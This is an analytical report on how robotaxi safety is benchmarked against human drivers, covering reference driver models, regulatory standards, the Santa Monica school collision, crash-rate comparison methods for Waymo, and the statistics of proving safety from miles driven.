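Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with human drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events and replaced the volunteers' braking with each model's response.

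The simpler model braked in 34 of the 38 events. In 27 of these it braked later than the volunteer had, and the median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed three times. Only 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash if nobody had braked, so the model failed in one in eight of the conflicts that needed a response. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model waits for the same fixed time however fast the other car approaches. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but erred toward braking early. It braked earlier than the volunteers in 28 events, once for a car that was still two lanes away.

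Two-thirds of the volunteers in the sample were under 35, so they were hardly elite drivers. The researchers left out distracted drivers and crashes, which makes the humans look better, but only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. A regulator who relied on the simpler model could therefore approve a system that crashes where ordinary young drivers do not. A regulator who relied on the Fuzzy Safety Model might blame a system for a crash that no careful person would have avoided, because the model had already slowed down for a slight wobble that a person would have ignored.

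Waymo uses a more elaborate model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. It mainly improves the timing of the driver's response. In real traffic it is often unclear when a danger begins, since a car may edge out of a side street over several seconds. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the underlying idea, which is to measure response time from the moment something first contradicts what the driver expected. The driver then responds as the surprising evidence accumulates. Kusano and colleagues model the relationship between this evidence and the response time as a straight line.

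response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. When a pedestrian leaps out, the ramp-up time is short and the modelled driver responds quickly, while a slow drift takes longer to recognise. Waymo estimated the line from recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. It can make the modelled driver quicker by lowering *a*, which is roughly like choosing a better percentile of the population. It uses a lower *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

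To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as the modelled human driver within each group of similar conflicts, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. It doesn't have to do as well in every simulation, partly because the modelled driver has an unfair advantage. Waymo simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses the best of the three results.

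Kusano and colleagues say that no driver performs as well as NIEON all the time, because everybody sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something. When Waymo's researchers put the model into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, as the driver responding to somebody else's mistake, it prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk. This makes NIEON a much higher standard than the average driver. But Waymo itself chooses the value of *a*, so an outsider can't tell from the phrase "attentive human" how quick that human is.

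Small modelling decisions can greatly change how a simulated human driver performs. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a model that reproduces the main features of how people avoided collisions in three kinds of conflict. Removing the gradual build-up of evidence from the model drastically shortened its response times in all three. A regulator therefore needs to see a reference model tested on real emergencies, as Olleja and colleagues tested the models in Regulation 157, before accepting a comparison with it.

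Waymo's tests also cover only conflicts that another road user starts. They measure how well the car responds once a conflict has begun, but a careful driver also prevents conflicts by slowing down near a playground or hanging back from a cyclist who looks unsteady.

### Lists of behaviours

Britain plans to assess how self-driving vehicles drive. Under its ten draft principles, the vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. They should also make the roads safer for everyone, take care around vulnerable road users, respond to the emergency services and stay within their design limits. Under the tenth, makers should design vehicles for the territory where they will drive. Any human data they use for comparison should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired,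 undistracted and law-abiding, so a comparison with the average driver in San Francisco would presumably not be enough.

Turning such a list into a test requires deciding how well the vehicle must do each thing. Britain's driving-test agency and vehicle approval authority have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers, intending it first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact level for automated lane keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This is well above the level of an ordinary licence holder, and an assessor can recognise it from experience.

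A driving test suits software better than people in one respect, because many people drive carefully for the examiner and carelessly for years afterwards, while software doesn't change how it drives because it has passed. But an examiner who watches a person drive well for an hour can assume that the person would also recognise a fallen tree or a child in a Halloween costume. Software may drive flawlessly for the same hour and then fail on something that no human would find difficult, so it needs a much wider range of tests.

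The British government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible, but only crash records can confirm it. The Act therefore also requires ministers to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform.

### When a system could do better than a person

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. The brakes can slow the car at 7 m/s². An attentive person might take 0.75 seconds to react, and a machine 0.2 seconds.

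| | Reacts in 0.75 seconds | Reacts in 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 10.1 m | 2.7 m |
| Distance left | 7.9 m | 15.3 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 12.8 m | 12.8 m |
| Result | Hits the pedestrian | Stops 2.5 m short |

The slower car is still moving fast when it reaches the pedestrian.

impact speed = √(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 7.9) = 8.3 m/s, or about 19 mph

A system that reacts in 0.75 seconds meets the human standard here, and a reference model with the same reaction time would class the collision as unpreventable. But suppose the maker could have built the system to react in 0.2 seconds and chose a cheaper computer instead. The pedestrian could fairly complain that the maker could have prevented the injury and didn't. It would be a poor defence to say that a human driver would also have hit them, because a human can't choose a faster reaction time.

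Some respondents to the British government made a broader version of this complaint, that the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low. They thought it was not high even for people and was unambitious for machines with these capabilities. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for one were already part of careful and competent driving. It also worried that demanding more than the UN rules would delay the vehicles and their benefits to road safety.

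Requiring every system to do its best has other drawbacks. A car that brakes at the first sign of danger will often brake unnecessarily, as the Fuzzy Safety Model does, and the car behind may hit it. If each company's cars had to be as safe as its technology allowed, the company with the best sensors would face the strictest rule, which would discourage others from buying good sensors.

A regulator can avoid this perverse incentive by looking at the technology available to the whole industry. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggested a way to do so in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*. They were reviewing Japan's proposal for an attentive-driver model of the kind that Regulation 157 now contains, and criticised it for, among other things, ignoring what modern technology could add. They proposed a second test based on a "safety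 envelope", a space that the car must keep clear around itself. For a car following another, the calculation is roughly as follows.

safe distance = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − braking distance of the car ahead

They propose counting a collision as unpreventable only if both the modelled human and a car following the envelope rules would crash. In simulated cut-ins at 60 kilometres an hour, the envelope rules classed more collisions as preventable than the driver model did, even with a slow reaction time of one second, because they respond to sideways movement earlier. Regulators could also tighten the envelope's numbers as technology improves. But the envelope can't show whether a system is statistically safer than people, so it would have to supplement the human comparison until regulators had more experience.

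The human standard works best as a minimum. The British government has good reasons for not basing the standard on a better driver whom nobody can describe, but those reasons do not excuse a maker who leaves out a cheap and effective improvement. Under ALARP the maker would already have to justify leaving out the faster computer, and the UN requirement of freedom from unreasonable risk gives regulators another basis for requesting that justification.

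A careful driver who slows down beforehand can also protect the pedestrian without a machine's quick reactions. At 25 mph, a driver who took 0.75 seconds to react would stop in 17.3 metres, just in time.

### The Santa Monica school collision

The difference between reacting well and driving carefully mattered on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision. At about 8:30 am, the car was driving away empty at 17 mph after dropping off a passenger in front of the school and turning a corner. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked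 but hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Five days later, Waymo defended the car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It said the car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

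Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The claim is believable because a small difference in timing could account for the difference in speed. If the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², the car needed to start braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner. But this also makes the 14 mph figure sensitive to the model's assumptions. A human who reacted 0.2 seconds faster than Waymo's model would have hit the girl at between 9 and 10 mph.

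The car may look even better compared with an average driver. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to police, the girl had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

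A careful driver, however, might have approached more slowly. It was drop-off time, and children were likely to climb out of the queuing cars. The limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from just under 16. At 15 mph, the car might therefore have stopped before reaching her.

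√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

A car going 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had reacted as quickly and braked as hard. People could disagree about whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly, since 17 mph was already well below the limit.

Waymo's comparison does not settle this, because it models only what an attentive human would have done once the girl appeared. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating the car's approach. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, says that the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It will also examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. In March the NTSB was still working to determine the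 probable cause. If the investigators decide that a careful driver would have slowed down further, the car will have beaten the attentive human in Waymo's model but fallen short of the careful and competent driver.

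## Comparing crash rates between robotaxis and people

To apply a relative target, a regulator needs crash rates for both the system and people. In the United States, these rates come from records that were not designed to be compared. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and for the first four years this covered any contact that caused even the slightest damage. Human drivers' crashes are usually counted only if someone reports them to the police. More than half are never reported, including about a third of those that injure someone. Dividing each set of crashes by its mileage, without adjusting for this difference in reporting, would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

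### What makes a comparison fair

Analysts must first count the same kinds of crashes for robotaxis and human drivers. Federal robotaxi crash records include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which few drivers would report to the police. Analysts can count only crashes involving something recorded for both groups, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, or they can read the company's account of each crash and judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported it.

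Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash would exaggerate the harm that robotaxis do, because fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however small the dent. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed.

The analyst then adds back the crashes that people never report.

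actual crashes = reported crashes ÷ (1 − share unreported)

Waymo uses a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this, it divides the reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises that rate by 47 percent, so the comparison depends heavily on the estimate. Researchers derived the estimate from police reports, insurance data and a telephone survey, and it may be wrong for a particular city.

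The two rates should also come from the same streets. Robotaxi passengers tend to want rides in the dense parts of a city, where human drivers crash more often. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown, while robotaxis do 70 percent of theirs there.

human rate across the city: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 per million miles

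human rate on the robotaxis' mix of streets: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 per million miles

A fleet with four crashes per million miles could look worse than the city average even if it crashes less than people do on the same mix of streets. Waymo therefore adjusts human crash rates for where its cars drive, using map cells of about half a square mile. When it introduced this method in October 2024, its estimates of human crash rates rose by 18 to 29 percent, depending on the severity of the crash, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

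Finally, the analyst has to count crashed vehicles on both sides. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other.

crashes: 1 ÷ 200 miles = 0.5 per 100 miles

crashed vehicles: 2 ÷ 200 miles = 1 per 100 miles

Suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a driver outside the fleet. Its operator records one crash in 100 miles, because the fleet's mileage excludes the other driver's miles. Each of the two people also had one crash in 100 miles, so the robotaxi did as well as they did. But an analyst who compared its rate with 0.5 crashes per 100 miles would wrongly conclude that it crashes twice as often.

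The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often give the number of crashes, not the number of vehicles in them. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles driven.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and weights the result to reflect the districts where its cars drive. It counts every crash in which another vehicle, person or object touched one of its moving or waiting cars, whoever was at fault.

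| | Serious injury or death | Airbag inflated in any vehicle | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo crashes | 3 | 80 | 183 |
| Crashes expected of human drivers | 58 | 437 | 1,024 |
| Waymo rate per million miles | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Human rate per million miles | 0.21 | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% confidence interval | 85% to 99% | 77% to 85% | 79% to 85% |

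The crash counts follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events, to those counts, with the human rate taken as exact. They show how far chance alone could have moved the results, but they don't account for mistakes in the comparison itself, such as a wrong estimate of how many crashes people leave unreported.

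One of Waymo's most prominent claims, that at least 841 people avoided injury, depends partly on that estimate. The company subtracted 183 actual crashes from 1,024 expected ones. But Waymo assumes that human drivers would never have reported nearly 330 of the expected crashes. Without those, the difference would be a little over 500.

The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't correct for the crashes that people leave unreported, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo counts a crash as a serious-injury crash only after obtaining a police report that confirms the injury, and lists it as unknown until then, so the total of three could rise. That total is also too small to support a separate comparison of deaths.

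The results have been stable as the fleet has grown. Quartz (2026) reported a 94 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes over the 220 million miles to March. Waymo therefore drove about 50 million miles in the following three months.

### The insurance institute's study

The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. It used a different method, and about as many driverless miles as Waymo now covers in three months. The study started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

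For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name on its side. In most cases two of the three researchers agreed, which settled the answer, and they discussed the rest. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, including 64 that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. They compared these with about 900,000 crashed vehicles in police records for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, again leaving out freeways.

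| | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 50 million | 222 billion | |
| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |

Teoh and colleagues tried to remove from Waymo's total the crashes that people would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. This avoids relying on the 32 percent estimate but requires many judgements. The injury result is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, the records do not show how badly anyone was hurt. If all seven were counted as injury crashes and the human figure stayed the same, the reduction would be 72 percent.

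The researchers regard their judgements as conservative, because only 68 percent of the crashes they classed as reportable had recorded police involvement. But 16 percent of the 577 crashes they rejected, or about 92, also had police involvement. If they had counted every crash with police involvement and no others, they would have had about 180 instead of 159. Those totals cover all companies, but a similar increase for Waymo would reduce its advantage only from 68 to about 64 percent.

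The companies also write the accounts that the researchers had to judge. Jang had a language model sort such accounts in a similar way. Of the 512 crashes that had a police agency on record, the model labelled 240 as not reportable. In nearly all of those 240, the company's account did not mention the police. The institute's researchers could see the other fields in each record, but the written accounts were their main evidence.

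### Insurance claims

Insurance records depend less on the police. Waymo (2024) describes a study it did with Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies. The study compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. A liability claim is a demand that a driver or company pay for damage to someone else. The study uses these claims as a rough measure of crashes the driver caused, whereas the police and federal data include crashes where another driver was entirely to blame.

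Insurance-Canada.ca (2025) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. These were 88 and 92 percent fewer than the baseline, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as about 70 percent, with chance explaining the difference.

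The study also compares Waymo with human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, to check whether Waymo does well merely because its cars are new. These drivers had fewer claims than drivers overall, but Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than they did, so modern brakes and crash-avoidance features explain little of the difference. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is less independent than the institute's work.

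### Why the results differ, especially in San Francisco

The institute found that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had police-reportable crashes only 35 percent less often than human drivers there. This is a surprisingly small difference, given that Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | IIHS: injury crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
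| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | None recorded | 84% lower |

Much of the contrast disappears when both sides count injury crashes, where the institute's own data give a reduction of 76 percent. The police-reportable result is lower partly because California's police records are missing many crashes that only damage property, as Waymo's release notes point out. The institute's figures are consistent with this. In Phoenix, 29 percent of the human crashes on record injured someone, compared with 53 percent in San Francisco. San Franciscans are unlikely to have so few minor crashes. More probably, the police there never record them, which makes the human crash rate too low. (Arizona also requires drivers to report damage above $300, against $1,000 in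 California.)

The two studies also take their human crash rates from different areas. The institute's human figures cover the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, because official mileage is available in that form. Waymo's driverless cars operated mostly within San Francisco itself during the institute's study period, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive. This difference helps explain why Waymo's human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers 6.71 to about 4.6, so most of the gap must come from other differences. Location is the most obvious one.

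Official mileage estimates are another source of error. The estimate for the San Francisco area rose by 29 percent in 2024, although recorded crashes fell slightly. As a result, the human crash rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting of mileage. Waymo's crash rate is uncertain too, because it had only 25 police-reportable crashes in the city. Even if the human rate were exact, the true reduction could be from 4 to 58 percent by the Poisson method.

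Waymo's benchmark matches the city's streets better, and the reduction it gives for injuries there is probably closer to the truth. But outsiders can apply the institute's method to any urban area without modelling crash risk block by block.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's method shows a smaller reduction in injury crashes than the institute's does, so it does not always favour the company. Waymo counts any reported injury, while the institute left out many minor ones, such as when somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. The two analyses also cover different periods, with Waymo's figures running to June 2026.

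The Austin result matters least because the institute counted only two Waymo crashes there, in about half a million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48 percent lower than people's instead of 3 percent higher.

### How much the objections matter

Waymo's employees developed the benchmark, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. But they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, the crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo has also revised its figures after outside comments, and in October 2024 it thanked two readers for prompting some of its changes. In the same release, it introduced the location adjustment, which improved its results, and began counting injuries of unknown severity, which made them slightly worse.

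The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which outsiders cannot easily check. Still, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to conceal an injury rate as high as the human benchmark. The institute also has some connection to the company, since Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for studies of this kind with Waymo researchers.

A more serious objection is that Waymo's cars do much of their driving on slow streets. In the institute's data, 48 percent of the company's police-reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, though the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Waymo's location adjustment corrects for part of this, but half a square mile can contain both a quiet residential street and a fast six-lane road. If Waymo's cars use quiet streets more than people do, some of their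 advantage comes from the route.

Time of day may bias the comparison against the company. About 41 percent of its crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, and people crash more often per mile late at night. Neither study can adjust for this, because human mileage is available only as an annual figure.

Both studies leave out freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' crashes in the institute's cities happened. This is fair because driverless Waymos did not use freeways during the institute's study period. Waymo plans to publish a separate freeway comparison once it has enough miles.

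The company says it uses the average driver as its benchmark, including drunk and distracted people, because it wants to measure the effect of replacing current driving. This reasoning is reasonable for a council that wants fewer injuries, but not for a regulator that wants a car to match a careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues similarly write that a lower crash rate than people have does not in itself make a system safe.

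Robotaxis also drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty car involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags also inflate in empty cars, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The airbag figures are good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for Waymo's results.

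The calculation below estimates how much three of these issues could change Waymo's injury figures. For drunk driving, it uses the earlier adjustment of 0.73, which comes from fatal crashes and probably overcorrects because alcohol is less common in minor crashes. For empty cars, it assumes that their crashes injured people as often as crashes of occupied cars did.

| Assumption | Waymo injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
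|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 183 | 696 | 74% |
| No drunk drivers | 183 | 748 | 76% |
| Empty cars treated as occupied | 253 | 1,024 | 75% |
| All three together | 253 | 508 | 50% |

Even with all three changes, Waymo's cars have half as many injury crashes as people. That figure understates Waymo's advantage, because people leave some injury crashes unreported and an empty car puts fewer people at risk. But the table does not adjust for distraction or for the choice of quieter streets, so it can't be used to compare Waymo with the best human drivers.

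### Why the results do not transfer to other companies

Cruise drove in the same city as Waymo but had a much worse record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares early crash rates in San Francisco, including minor collisions. Waymo had 14 crashes per million miles in its driverless pilot, slightly fewer than the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise had 59 in its pilot and 64 once it began its full driverless service. The driverless figures are based on only about 58 crashes and are not adjusted for where or when the cars drove. Even so, a council that approved Cruise because of Waymo's record would have taken a large risk.

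The companies use different software, sensors and operating areas, so there is no reason to expect similar crash rates. Even Waymo's record may not predict its performance in a new city or vehicle. The company has begun testing its system in Hyundai's Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board, and the published figures combine all its earlier software and hardware.

Other companies would need their own comparisons, but the mileage data are missing. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Tesla's figures can't be used instead because they cover cars that a person supervises.

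According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo has by far the largest fleet, so nobody can tell from these counts whether its rivals crash more or less often per mile.

The crash reports are also hard to use. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searches the 2021 to 2024 records for "none" finds 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and could easily conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

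Since a change to the federal rules in June 2025, companies no longer have to report most collisions that cause $1,000 of damage or less, which brings the rules closer to those for human drivers. But they must still report these minor collisions if only one vehicle is involved or if the automated car hits something. The crash reports therefore include minor crashes in which a robotaxi hits another car but leave out similar ones in which the other car hits the robotaxi. Records of crashes by human drivers don't have this imbalance, so Waymo decided to stop comparing property-damage crashes with a human benchmark.

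IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles, and to keep one clear record for each crash. A regulator could then compare Zoox with Waymo in the same city and notice within months if either company's cars were becoming more dangerous.

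## How many miles amount to proof

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but too few to show the same for deaths. Human drivers have fatal crashes so rarely that a more dangerous fleet could still cover a long distance without one.

### The zero-event rule

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − *r*. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which for very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).

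A company whose fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash can use this record to argue that its true rate of fatal crashes is below *r* per mile. If the rate were *r* or higher, the chance of having no fatal crashes would be at most e^(−*rn*). Once that chance falls to 5 percent, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below *r*.

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = ln 20 = 2.996

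*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

In 2025, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA (2026).

*n* = 2.996 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) = 272 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly this far by June 2026. But the rule requires that there be no fatal crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had already been in two.

The distance required also depends on the fatality rate for human driving. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, it would have been 252 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles, although the first quarter tends to have the lowest rate of the year. A separate National Safety Council estimate, in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, is 1.12 for the half-year, which would require 267 million miles.

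### After a death, or for a stronger claim

If one death occurs, the company has to calculate the chance of seeing at most one.

e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 4.74

The same reasoning gives the distance for any number of deaths. To claim that its cars are at least 20 percent safer than people, the company has to replace 1.10 with 0.88, which makes every distance a quarter longer.

| Deaths so far | Miles to show "no worse than people" | Miles to show "at least 20 percent better" |
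|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 340 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 539 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 715 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 881 million |

A company can't choose which row it ends up in, so to plan a test it has to guess how safe its cars are and work out how far they must drive to have a good chance of passing. The following distances give at least an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

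| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 13 billion |
| 50 percent | 1.8 billion |
| 80 percent | 570 million |

Small safety improvements take a great many miles to prove. A car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers has to drive more than twenty times as far to prove it as one that is 80 percent safer, because over any shorter distance the difference could easily be due to luck.

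### RAND's calculations in 2016

The best-known calculations of this kind come from RAND. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked whether companies could prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. At the time, Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 vehicles and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to match the human rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A lower confidence level would require far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for vehicle components, and at that level 63 million miles would be enough today.

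They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent if that rate matched human drivers'.

deaths needed = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96

miles needed = 96 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion

This would take the hundred cars about 400 years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates that, under the RAND method, it would take 4.97 billion miles to prove that a car is safer than human drivers if it is really 20 percent safer, and that the fleet would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. Even then, the car would have at best a 50 percent chance of passing the test, so the table above gives a much larger figure.

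Early in 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover the hundred cars' yearly distance in under six weeks. At that pace, it would have passed 360 million miles by early December 2026, but 8.8 billion would still be about 40 years away.

Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds. They argued that nobody could drive enough miles to prove a self-driving car safe before release, and Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after release, as a taxi service on public streets.

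### Fatal crashes involving driverless cars

By October 2026, driverless Waymo cars had been in three fatal crashes. All three Waymo cars were empty, and the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the crashes.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Westword, a human driver hit the Waymo from behind while it was stopped in traffic. At least five other vehicles were involved, and one person died.

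The second was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot, with its signal on, and yielding to a pedestrian on the sidewalk. A motorcycle hit its rear left corner and the rider fell into the next lane. Another car ran the rider over less than a second later, and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).

The third was in Dallas in August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. According to details from Waymo in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), its car detected the man about 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 before he struck its side. Police said nobody was at fault.

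The count may rise because a crash on 16 November that involved two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

An Uber test car also killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a backup driver at the wheel. Other companies' driverless cars are harder to assess. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The lack of reported deaths there is therefore weak evidence of safety.

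Two of Waymo's three fatal crashes fall within its published 271 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, and by chance they would cause two or fewer about 43 percent of the time. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from one-twelfth to well over twice the national rate.

This comparison is rough, because the national rate counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, while Waymo's figure counts crashes involving its cars. A fatal crash often involves two vehicles, so the average vehicle is in one more often than the death rate suggests. Allowing for this might raise the expected number from three to four, but a count of two would still be unsurprising. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Koopman writes in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*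 that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are even as safe as human drivers when it comes to deaths.

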